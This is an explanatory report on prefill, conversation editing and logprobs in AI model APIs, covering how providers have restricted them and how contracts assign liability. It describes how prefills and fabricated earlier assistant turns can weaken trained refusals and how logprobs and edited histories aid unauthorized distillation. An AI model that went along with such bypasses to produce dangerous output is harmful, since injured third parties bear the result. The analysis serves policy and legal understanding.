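# Who is responsible when API and interface features weaken an AI model's safeguards

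## What are prefill, conversation editing and logprobs, and who controls them?

Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell much of the access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. That software often has more control over the model than a person typing into a chat window. Depending on the service, it can supply the first words of the model's answer (prefill), change or invent earlier turns of the conversation (conversation editing), or request the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have written (logprobs). Programmers have routine uses for all three, but these features can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or help a competitor copy the model. Responsibility for the damage could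 lie with the company that made the model, a company that passed the feature along, or the person who used it.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. These probabilities are written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far and xₜ is the next one. They are the model's only output. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

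A chat is a single text of this kind. Software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's questions and the model's earlier answers into one sequence, with markers to show whose turn each part is. The model runs the same calculation on text labelled as its own whether it wrote that text or somebody else typed it in. However, models have shown some ability to tell when a response began with someone else's words, according to an article on API design that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum.

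### The three features

A prefill is text that the caller (whoever's software sends the request) writes in the model's name and puts at the end of the conversation. The model continues from there, and the response contains only the continuation, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains for the Claude models. The classic use is to get clean data. For example, a program may need its answer in JSON, a structured format that opens with a curly brace. Without a prefill, the model may start with a sentence introducing the data, which the program can't parse. If the caller supplies the brace, the most likely next token is the start of the data. Anthropic once recommended this in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers. An instruction in the system prompt can ask for the same thing but, as Anthropic acknowledges, cannot guarantee how the response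 starts.

Conversation editing is possible because Anthropic's API, by default, keeps no record of a conversation between requests, a design choice that has little to do with safety. The caller sends the full history with every request and can change any of it. Anthropic tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Text written in the model's name counts as a prefill only when it comes last in the conversation.

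Developers usually edit conversations to shorten them. A model can take in only so much text, and response quality degrades as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Developers therefore replace the older turns with a summary. In a sixty-turn conversation about planning a kitchen, for example, the first fifty turns might become a paragraph of measurements and budget, while the last ten are kept word for word. The developer's own code can do the summarizing, or Anthropic's servers can do it, either on request or whenever the conversation passes a set length. This kind of editing is generally uncontroversial, even though the model bases its next reply on an altered record of the conversation. Developers also edit histories to remove passwords and personal data.

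Logprobs differ from prefill and conversation editing because the caller only reads them and writes nothing. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) defines a logprob as log(p), where p is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. A token that is certain has a logprob of 0, and any other token has a negative one. Suppose a shop's software asks a model whether an email is a complaint, yes or no, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45. The visible answer is "yes", and the logprobs, which use natural logarithms, are about −0.60 and −0.80. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the visible answer would also be "yes", but the logprobs would be about −0.01 and −4.61.

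The developer is looking for that gap. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* suggests flagging an answer for human review when the top two logprobs are closer together than a chosen margin, and most sensible margins would flag the first email. Together AI, which runs other developers' models and sells access to them, treats a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7 as a signal to pass the question to a stronger model. These numbers measure the model's certainty, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model was more than 99% sure that an article contained enough information to answer a question, but the article covered the question only in part.

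### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers protect their models in layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence-in-depth. Training, deployment and later monitoring each have their own safeguards, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. For questions of responsibility, the important distinction is between safeguards in the model and safeguards outside it.

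A model-level safeguard is trained into the model, chiefly as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. External safeguards operate outside the model and include classifiers (separate programs that sort text into safe and unsafe) for inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. OpenAI describes combining trained behaviour with classifiers in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of a free classifier that applies whatever policy a developer writes.

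Giving a caller extra control affects trained refusals and classifiers differently. A model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other text, so training can only make refusal more probable given the text that comes before. The more of that text a caller controls, especially the part in the model's own voice, the more the caller controls what the refusal depends on. A classifier is a separate program with its own output, so permission to write the opening of the model's answer doesn't let a caller write any of the classifier's verdict.

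*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a 2026 study, found that prefill attacks worked consistently against all the major open-weight models, which anyone can download.

External safeguards can also fail. Sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. External safeguards also use computing power, which someone has to decide to commit. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and a slower reasoning model on whatever they flag, and in some launches this safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power. A classifier protects only the service whose operator switched it on, whereas a refusal trained into a model remains part of it wherever it is used, even if the refusal has been weakened.

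### Two kinds of harm

Most of the worry about prefill and conversation editing is that the model will write something it would otherwise have refused, and someone will act on it and hurt a third party.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Unauthorized distillation first harms the model provider, because a rival gets cheaply what the provider spent heavily to develop. It may later harm the public too. Anthropic argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has a commercial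 interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because harvested answers to coding problems contain few refusals for a model to learn from.

Logprobs matter mainly in this second story. From the text alone, a copying model learns that the original answered "yes" to the email question. With logprobs, it also learns that the original was split 55 to 45, so each example teaches it more. The O'Reilly article reports that distillation takes longer without logprobs and that Anthropic has never returned them. The campaigns Anthropic describes therefore had to do without them, so logprobs seem to make copying easier without being necessary for it. Conversation editing is part of both stories. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes changes to earlier turns as a common technique in illicit distillation, and the company now restricts some of them on its newer models.

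The two harms also fall under different areas of law. A provider whose model someone has copied usually has a contract with the account holder and can claim that the account holder broke it. An injured stranger has no contract with anyone involved and must rely on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. Tort law is less useful to the provider because American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes.

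### Who can switch the features on and off

Up to four parties are involved when someone uses an AI model. The model provider trains the model and offers it to others. A host runs a model that someone else made and sells access to it, as the big cloud platforms do. A deployer builds a product on the model and decides which controls its customers get (the European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition of "deployer"). The end user uses the product.

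One person or company can have several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT. A programmer who calls an API for personal use is both the deployer and the end user.

Who controls these features depends largely on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on servers controlled by the provider or by a host under agreement with it. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Anyone who does has all three features, because they are ways of using the token-by-token procedure.

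| Party | Prefill | Conversation editing | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a closed model | Accepts or rejects it, model by model | Can check incoming histories and reject altered ones | Returns them, limits their number or withholds them |
| Provider of an open-weight model | No control over copies that others run | No control over copies that others run | No control over copies that others run |
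| Host of a closed model | Mostly follows the provider, but may keep older models in service longer | Mostly follows the provider | Mostly follows the provider |
| Host of an open-weight model | Decides for its own service | Decides for its own service | Decides for its own service |
| Deployer | Can expose or hide what the API accepts | Can offer it wherever its own software keeps the history | Can request them, and can show them to users or keep them back |
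| End user | Has it if the product offers it | Has it if the product offers it | Has them if the product shows them |

A provider loses almost all control over an open-weight model once it is released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI also could not see the misuse, because it does not receive the data that people send to copies they run themselves. The model card adds that some developers and businesses will need their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's API. So when an open-weight model gives a harmful answer through a hosted service, only the host and the deployer could have had a classifier in place to block it.

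Hosts of closed models have less influence, but they can keep offering a model that accepts prefills after its maker has stopped serving it. Anthropic's API rejects prefills on every model newer than the Claude 4.5 generation, and Anthropic has already retired one of the 4.5 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the platforms it operates. But partner-operated platforms set their own retirement dates, as Anthropic tells its customers.

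Some software sits between the developer and the model provider and doesn't fit neatly into any of the four places. LiteLLM passes requests in one common format to models from many companies, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* documents a single setting that turns on prefill for DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. In its example, the question is who won the World Cup in 2022, the developer supplies "Argentina", and the model finishes the sentence. A developer using LiteLLM can therefore use prefill without reading the model provider's own instructions or any warnings in them.

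Deployers differ in how much control they give users. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a chat service at the American college that lets users turn the summarizing of long conversations on or off, choose when it starts and edit the summary. Another deployer might handle all of this without showing users. A deployer using a closed model can offer prefill and logprobs only to the extent that the API provides them. Conversation editing depends less on the provider, because a deployer that stores the conversation history can let users rewrite it even if no provider advertises such a feature.

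### A writing app

In a hypothetical case, a model provider documents a prefill option for developers, and a company builds a writing app that offers it as a button labelled "edit the reply and continue". A novelist whose villain is too polite rewrites two sentences of the reply, presses the button and gets the next paragraph in a nastier tone, as the company intended. Another user gets dangerous instructions with the same button, and someone who has never used the app or agreed to anyone's terms is injured as a result.

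The provider documented the feature and left it available. The app company offered it to the public and may have added a classifier. The user decided how to use it. If the app company bought its access through a cloud platform, that platform is also involved as the host.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. A company owes this duty, even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare explains in an analysis of AI developers' liability. The injured stranger can therefore bring a negligence claim against the provider or the app company, but to win they must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury in a sufficiently direct way. Whether the link was direct enough is likely to be contested, because a deliberate wrongdoer acted between the company's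 carelessness and the injury.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable no matter how careful they were. The best-known form covers defective products. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. It is far from obvious whether a button in a writing app or an option in an API can count as a product defect.

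An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses, often only those from outsiders' claims, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Art of Holding Harmless* (2019). If the app company has promised to indemnify the provider, the injured person's rights don't change. That person may still sue the provider, which can then claim its losses from the app company.

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole loss from any one of several liable parties, whatever that party's share of the fault. It applies in some American states, and the injured person cannot collect twice (IRMI, *Joint and several liability*). If a court found both companies liable under this rule, the stranger could recover everything from the provider, even if the court thought the app company was far more to blame. The user may have no money and the app company very little, so the provider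 could end up paying for harm caused by a button it did not design.

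## What have model providers done about these features, and why?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reduced what callers can do with their newest models. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills on new models in February, and in September it began checking whether callers had altered earlier parts of a conversation. That same month, OpenAI released its strongest model without logprobs. All three changes look like safeguards, since these features can weaken refusals or help people copy a model, but the companies' explanations are incomplete. Anthropic says that newer models no longer need prefills and that edited conversations help competitors copy its models. OpenAI gave no reason when it announced the loss of logprobs.

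### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model on which Anthropic refused prefills. If a request to this model ends with a message in the model's name, the API returns a 400 error (bad request) instead of a reply. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) cover the change in one sentence and give no reason for it. Every Claude model since has had the same limit, though Haiku, the line for fast, high-volume work, didn't get it until 7 October.

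Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, explains that newer models are more intelligent and follow instructions better, so most uses of prefill no longer need it. The guide suggests a replacement for each old use. A developer who supplied an opening brace to get JSON should use structured outputs, a feature that constrains the response to a format the developer has defined. To stop the model from introducing its answer, the developer can tell it not to and delete any introduction that still appears. If an answer breaks off halfway, the developer can quote the unfinished text in a new user message and ask the model to continue.

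Developers used to use prefills to "steer around unnecessary refusals". In its guide, Anthropic now tells them that a clear request should be enough, because Claude has become better at judging when to refuse. So Anthropic knew that prefills could get past refusals, but it doesn't mention in the guide that they can get past necessary ones too.

Anthropic came closer to a safety argument in its *System Card* (2026), which reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In some of those tests, a second AI model acts as an auditor and tries to get Claude to behave badly. The auditor can still write the beginning of Claude's answer, called a partial prefill, though customers can no longer do this through the public API. Anthropic told the model that scores these conversations not to hold the results of partial prefills against Claude on many of the criteria, because they don't reflect an opportunity for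 real-world misuse.

This shows that the withdrawal restricts only the public API. The model can still continue an answer that someone else has started, and Anthropic decides who can use that ability. This also shows that Anthropic considers the withdrawal to have closed a route to misuse, whatever its reason for making the change. The API still allows another route, in which callers invent a complete earlier answer from the model. Anthropic considers this less powerful than a partial prefill, but still measures how susceptible its models are to it.

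Safety may well have been one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping prefill, but that is a guess. Another guess is that prefill fits badly with models that reason before they answer. When Anthropic still recommended prefills, it didn't support them together with extended thinking, the setting that made Claude reason at length first. Several of its newest models always reason first. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 rejects prefills even when developers turn reasoning off.

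### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's other big change concerns conversation editing, and here it has been much more open about its motives.

Recent Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text would be valuable to anyone training a rival model, so Anthropic doesn't show it to customers in full. But the model needs its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues, and by default the API keeps no record between requests. Anthropic therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the caller as a "thinking block". The caller can't read the block but sends it back with the next request, and the API decrypts it for the model.

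Under this arrangement, a user could get Claude to reveal the reasoning inside a thinking block by changing the text before it, according to Anthropic's notice of the change. Preserved thinking fixes this by tying each block to what came before it. When a caller sends a block back, the API checks that the system prompt, the list of tools (outside programs that the model may call) and every earlier message are the same as when the model produced the block.

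Suppose, in the conversation about planning a kitchen, the user gives a budget of $10,000 in the third turn and Claude reasons about cabinets in the eighth. The developer's software later edits the third turn to make the budget $20,000. The block from the eighth turn no longer matches the text before it, so the API rejects the request. A block from the second turn would still pass, because nothing before it has changed.

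The developer could instead have left the third turn alone and added a new message saying that the budget had doubled. Anthropic recommends this, and tells developers to add to a conversation without changing earlier turns. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also describes a setting called "drop_block", which makes the API remove any block that fails the check and let the request through with the new budget. Claude then answers without that part of its reasoning, and the response can report which blocks the API removed. Anthropic calls the setting a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

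Callers can therefore still rewrite a conversation if they give up the reasoning that came after the change. This restriction is a sensible defence against people who want the reasoning, but it does very little against people who want a harmful answer. They can make up a conversation in which Claude has already answered several dangerous questions. The made-up answers have no thinking blocks, so the API has nothing to check. The ban on prefills doesn't stop this either, because it applies only to the last message.

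Anthropic says it aims to make distillation campaigns harder. Any benefit to public safety is indirect and comes from having fewer copied models that lack Claude's safeguards.

Two further restrictions work in a similar way. A Claude model can use thinking blocks from only some other models, which helps stop people from moving an advanced model's reasoning to a less capable model with weaker safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't use blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. On four recent models, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. This protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for banned distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts. If a block violates either restriction, the API leaves it out and the request still succeeds.

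### Which accounts and platforms are covered

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the check switched on for accounts created on or after 31 August. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 followed over the next five weeks with the same cut-off date. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. Older accounts were unaffected until 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out with the check switched on for all accounts.

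The check also applies on the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, so a distiller can't avoid it by opening a new account with Amazon. For the restriction on moving blocks between accounts, Anthropic treats the customer's organization as the account on its own API, the customer's AWS account as the account on Bedrock, and the individual project as the account on the Google-managed version of Claude.

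Resellers are a harder case. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, warns customers that Anthropic's check may not apply to requests made through it. A reseller can also have thousands of customers behind a single account with the model provider. If one customer misuses the model, the provider's least targeted remedy is to cut off the whole account.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built tools that make it possible to trace misuse past the deployer to the person who committed it. Since 20 October, a reseller or platform has been able to tell Anthropic which of its customers each request is for, and Anthropic can then restrict or ban that one customer. In June, OpenAI added a dashboard that shows a developer which requests OpenAI has blocked, sorted by an identifier that the developer attaches for each end user, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Both tools depend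 on deployers to supply the identifiers, however, and deployers' obligations are set largely by their contracts.

### OpenAI and the limits on logprobs

OpenAI's current chat APIs don't offer prefill, so the company had nothing to withdraw. Its restrictions concern logprobs.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it listed the loss of logprobs among the changes that developers should consider before switching. The loss follows from a rule in *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's migration guide for the whole GPT-6 family. Developers must remove any request for logprobs unless they have set the model's "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so it has no "none" setting and can never return logprobs.

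Under this rule, some models can return logprobs and others can't. GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, can run without reasoning, so it can return them. GPT-6.1 Sol, which followed a week later, requires at least "low" reasoning, so it can't. Logprobs are available again in GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, and also in the small and cheap GPT-6 Luna.

The same rule helps explain why accounts of the earlier GPT-5 models conflict. GPT-5 was a family of models with different reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 could return logprobs with reasoning set to "none", but the original GPT-5's lowest setting was "minimal", so it couldn't return them. Someone who tested only one model or setting could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

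OpenAI may have tied logprobs to reasoning to make copying harder, since logprobs give a distiller more information per answer and the strongest model is the one most worth copying. But the rule also removes temperature and top_p, which control how randomly each token is chosen and don't show the caller the model's probabilities. There may therefore be a technical reason as well.

Another plausible reason is that logprobs may hide a model's uncertainty when it reasons before answering. A model might be split 55 to 45 on whether an email is a complaint. If it answers immediately, the logprobs show the split. If it reasons first, it may settle on "yes" before it writes the visible answer, where "yes" may then have a probability close to 1. The developer would see only the logprobs for the visible answer, which would be a poor guide to which emails need a human reader. This is also speculation,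 and OpenAI may have had both reasons or neither.

OpenAI has so far relied partly on price to discourage conversation editing. Its API charges less for recently processed text that it can reuse, but only if the beginning of the conversation is unchanged. For GPT-6.1 Sol, input costs $2 per million tokens, or $0.10 if the text is reusable. A developer who edits an early message in a long conversation can therefore pay up to twenty times as much to have the model read the rest. OpenAI encourages developers to add new instructions at the end instead. Anthropic offers the same discount on Claude Opus 5.5 and mentions lower costs as a side benefit of preserved thinking.

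### Google, DeepSeek and the hosts of open-weight models

Other companies still promote features that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict. Google encourages developers to use logprobs with Gemini, a closed model, and Together AI recommends them too. DeepSeek and Mistral accept prefills, according to LiteLLM's documentation.

The difference makes commercial sense for DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the features anyway, so removing them from the developer's own API would inconvenience paying customers and keep nothing secret. A host is in much the same position, because a customer who wants prefill can go to another host with the same model. The argument about copying, which is behind Anthropic's clearest explanation, hardly applies to these companies, so if they restrict the features, it would have to be because of harmful output.

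The table shows the position in late 2026 for Anthropic's models, for OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, and for open-weight models.

| Models | Prefill | Editing earlier turns | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Allowed | Not offered |
| Claude 4.6 models, and later ones up to Claude Opus 5 | Rejected | Allowed | Not offered |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Allowed, but accounts created since 31 August 2026 lose any reasoning that follows the edit | Not offered |
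| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rejected | Allowed, but every account loses any reasoning that follows the edit | Not offered |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not offered | Possible, but can cost more | Not offered |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | Not offered | Possible, but can cost more | Only with reasoning set to "none" |
| Open-weight models, including DeepSeek's | Whoever runs the model decides | Whoever runs the model decides | Whoever runs the model decides |

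### What the changes cost developers

Anthropic announced the end of prefill on the day it released Claude Opus 4.6, the first model without it, so software that relied on prefill could break for anyone who switched that day. Developers who could wait had fairly generous notice, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to accept prefills on Anthropic's API until the company retired that model on 30 November, almost ten months after the announcement. Anthropic gave two months' notice of the retirement.

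Many of the developers who ran into trouble seem to have used prefill by accident, because their software sent conversations that ended with one of the model's own messages. Older Claude models treated such a message as the start of an answer and continued it, but newer ones return an error. In a support thread called *Discourse AI*, a user asked why a forum's chatbot had stopped working after a move from Claude 4.5 to 4.6. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, a customer of the data company Databricks, reported the same error from Claude Opus 4.7 and asked whether it was a known limitation.

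A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described a more expensive version of the problem in a forum post titled *Bug*. Claude would work normally for several turns and then crash, in one case after using 130 credits without producing anything useful. The user suspected that Antigravity was assembling the conversation incorrectly and putting one of Claude's messages last. If that is right, Google's software failed because Anthropic had removed a feature, and the customer paid for the failure. The sums were tiny, but the same chain of companies makes responsibility for serious harm difficult to assign.

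Makers of intermediate software had to fix the resulting failures for their users. Agno, which makes a framework for building AI agents, issued its fix on 2 April, eight weeks after the change (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). Some of its users had seen requests fail without any visible error. When a conversation ends with a message from the model, the framework now adds a short user message. This prevents the failures, but the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the old one.

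Another workaround, a third-party library, tries to restore the old behaviour by converting a developer's prefill into a system prompt instruction for Claude to begin its answer with exactly those words. Developers can install it by changing one line of code. Its author reports that the output is the same as before, which is probably true when the prefill is a curly brace or the first words of a story.

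A true prefill puts the caller's words at the start of the answer before the model begins writing, so the model can't open with a refusal. If the caller instead instructs the model to begin with those words, the model has to write them itself and can refuse a dangerous request. Instructions therefore restore most of prefill's convenience for developers without necessarily restoring its power for attackers. This is a safety argument for Anthropic's decision, although Anthropic never made that argument.

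Preserved thinking caused different problems, because it penalizes some edits that developers make for good reasons, probably most often replacing old turns with a summary. If Anthropic writes the summary on its own servers, the reasoning in later turns can stay valid. The company has also added ways to change the model's instructions and tools mid-conversation without editing earlier messages. Developers who use these alternatives get fewer errors and lower bills, but they give Anthropic some of their control over what stays in the model's context.

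Privacy is the most awkward case. If a user pastes a password into a conversation, a careful developer will want to delete it from the history. Anthropic tells developers who do this to also remove every thinking block that came after it, since the model's reasoning may have repeated the password. The advice is sound, but protecting the user's privacy this way removes some of the model's earlier reasoning.

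## What do the providers' contracts make their customers responsible for?

Anthropic and OpenAI make their business customers responsible for almost everything that end users do with the models. Customers usually promise to pay if a user's misuse leads to a lawsuit against the provider. The providers promise much less in return, mainly protection against copyright and other intellectual property claims. Neither company's terms cover a customer that offers the public a feature from the provider's own documentation. The closest terms are general bans on bypassing safeguards, which fit the case poorly.

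### The main terms

Developers who use Claude through the API accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate its *Usage Policy*. The commercial terms in force in May 2026 dated from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The current Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Services Agreement. The clause numbers in the table come from the May 2025 version, which OpenAI replaced with one effective on 1 January 2026. The newer version seems to keep the main terms. ConductAtlas quotes the same exceptions to the liability cap from it, and OpenAI kept the clauses on end users and bypassing in a version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and override the agreement if the two conflict.

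| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End users' conduct | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account (D.5, Service Account) | Customer is responsible for all activities under its account, including those of people using its application (3.2, End Users) |
| Bypassing safeguards | Not allowed if intentional and without Anthropic's authorization (Usage Policy, "Do Not Abuse Our Platform") | Not allowed, and customers must not permit users to do it (3.3(h), Restrictions) |
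| What the customer covers | Outsiders' claims related to inputs or to prohibited use (K.2, Claims Against Anthropic) | Outsiders' claims related to prohibited use, the customer's application, inputs or outputs (13.2, By Customer) |
| What the provider covers | Intellectual property claims (K.1, Claims Against Customer) | Intellectual property claims (13.1, By OpenAI) |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees, with no cap on indemnities (L.3, Limits on Liability) | Twelve months' fees, with no cap on indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct (14.2, Limitation on Amount of Liability) |
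| Suspension | If Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the rules (I.3, Suspension) | If the customer breaks the rules, the law requires it or there is a security emergency (8.2, Of the Services) |

### Responsibility for end users

These terms make a deployer responsible to the provider for its users, but that doesn't make the deployer liable to an injured third party. Under the customer agreement of xAI, which makes the Grok models, the customer is responsible to xAI for each end user, and the end users have no direct contract with xAI.

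OpenAI holds customers to two standards for their users' conduct. In the Services Agreement, customers promise not to "permit" users to break the restrictions, which suggests that a customer is in breach only if it at least tolerated the conduct. In the Service Terms, customers promise to "ensure" that users follow the API documentation. On an ordinary reading, a customer breaks that promise whenever a user departs from the documentation, however careful the customer was.

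A deployer would be wise to put the provider's usage rules in its own terms of use. Anthropic says its Usage Policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use other companies' products. But a novelist who signed up for a writing app may never have seen or agreed to that policy. Anthropic can block the novelist's requests, but would struggle to sue for breach of contract. The deployer has accepted responsibility for the novelist's conduct, and has a contractual claim against the novelist only if its own terms give it one.

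The disclosures Anthropic requires deployers to make to users have little to do with weakened safeguards. Deployers must tell users to check factual statements before relying on them (D.3, Limitations of Outputs), and those running a public chatbot must disclose at the start that it is an AI. A qualified person must also review medical, legal and other high-risk advice before it reaches the individual. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a deployer to explain that rewriting a model's answers can weaken its refusals.

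### When the documentation invites the use

Suppose the writing app runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepts prefills. Its "edit the reply and continue" button sends the user's edited text to the model as a prefill. Has the app company bypassed a safeguard?

Anthropic's Usage Policy bans intentionally bypassing "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" without prior authorization, and gives jailbreaking as an example. The app company has good arguments that its button is allowed. The button sends a kind of request that Anthropic built the API to accept. The company wanted to help novelists, so it didn't intend to bypass anything. It could also treat Anthropic's old guide to prefills as authorization, since the policy doesn't require authorization to be individual or in writing.

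Anthropic could reply that permission to use a feature doesn't cover everything people might do with it. When the company means to relax its safeguards, it uses programs such as its Cyber Verification Program, which customers have to apply for and meet eligibility criteria to join. A page about getting clean JSON is not such a program. This argument is strong against the user who pressed the button to get dangerous instructions, but it is much weaker against the app company and has almost no force against the novelist.

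The sensible reading is that the ban depends on why someone uses the feature. Anthropic treats conversation editing this way. In its notice about preserved thinking, it acknowledges that changing earlier context has legitimate uses, which it still supports, and repeats that illicit distillation is prohibited. OpenAI also treats editing as ordinary. When it released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, it told developers that the API now handled reasoning differently after they edit the start of a conversation, and directed them to a migration guide. It would therefore struggle to argue later that such an edit is in itself a bypass.

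OpenAI's ban is less helpful to deployers, because it isn't limited to intentional bypassing and has no exception for authorized use. The express ban is also fairly recent. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, did not expressly ban bypassing safety measures, although customers did have to follow OpenAI's policies.

The ban probably still applies when a deployer uses a documented feature. A deployer might argue otherwise, because the Service terms require it to follow the documentation, and those terms take precedence over the agreement that contains the ban. But precedence matters only if the rules conflict, and a customer can obey both by using the feature for harmless purposes.

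Courts often read unclear contract language against the party that wrote it. That would favour deployers, since most of them have no say in the standard terms. Anthropic has tried to rule this out with a clause (M.6, Interpretation) under which neither side counts as the drafter. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such clause. Both companies also send most disputes to private arbitration, so there may never be a public ruling on what "bypass" means.

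The deployer's position gets worse once it knows about misuse. If the app company advertised its button as a way to get answers that Claude would normally refuse to give, it would be breaking the ban under any interpretation. If it only received repeated complaints and left the button unchanged, the breach would be less clear, but the company would increasingly appear to be permitting the bypass.

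### Who pays after a lawsuit

The meaning of "bypass" has a limited effect on who ultimately pays. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against an outsider's claim if the claim relates to prohibited use by the customer *or its users*, and must pay any resulting judgment. The user who got dangerous instructions broke the Usage Policy, so these duties apply even if the app company didn't break it.

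The customer's promise also covers claims related to inputs, which Anthropic defines as whatever the customer or its users submit. Prefills and edited conversations are both inputs, so the app company could owe an indemnity even if nobody bypassed a safeguard. OpenAI's version is broader because it covers any outsider's claim related to the customer's application or the model's outputs.

Suppose the app company paid Anthropic $30,000 in fees over the past year, and a court orders Anthropic to pay the injured stranger $2 million. If the indemnity applies, the app company owes Anthropic the full $2 million, because the cap doesn't limit indemnities.

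Now suppose the stranger sues the app company and wins the same amount. Anthropic has promised to cover intellectual property claims but not injuries, so the app company has no indemnity. It could argue that Anthropic was negligent too and should contribute. Anthropic would probably answer that its cap applies to negligence claims related to the terms. If that is right, the app company would get at most $30,000 from Anthropic and would have to find at least $1.97 million elsewhere. Although the contract sets the same cap for both companies, it protects Anthropic far more in this case.

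The exclusions in K.3 give the app company one possible defence, because Anthropic can't claim the indemnity to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. Negligence isn't listed. The app company could argue that carelessly leaving prefill available was a violation of law, but that phrase more naturally means breaking a statute.

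The app company may do better under California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. California courts have often been reluctant to make one company pay for another's active negligence under a general indemnity that doesn't mention negligence. If the stranger's complaint is mainly about Anthropic's design of the API, the app company has a decent argument for paying less than the full sum. OpenAI's customers may need this argument more, because their indemnity has no list of exclusions.

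Anthropic's terms also give control of the defence to the party paying the indemnity (K.4, Process), so a three-person app company could end up choosing Anthropic's lawyers in a case about Anthropic's own API. Anthropic could refuse a settlement that made it admit wrongdoing, but it might still prefer to run the case itself, even if that meant giving up some or all of the indemnity.

Providers are less well protected when they are the victims. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban customers from using their models to train competing ones, but Anthropic's terms exclude damages for lost profits and limit other damages to a year's fees, as far as the law allows. Lost profits are likely to be most of what a company loses when someone copies its model. OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer that breaks its restrictions, and its cap on damages does not apply if the misconduct was wilful, as deliberate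 distillation presumably would be. Anthropic's better remedies are to cut off access and seek a court order to stop the copying.

### Hosts, resellers and open-weight models

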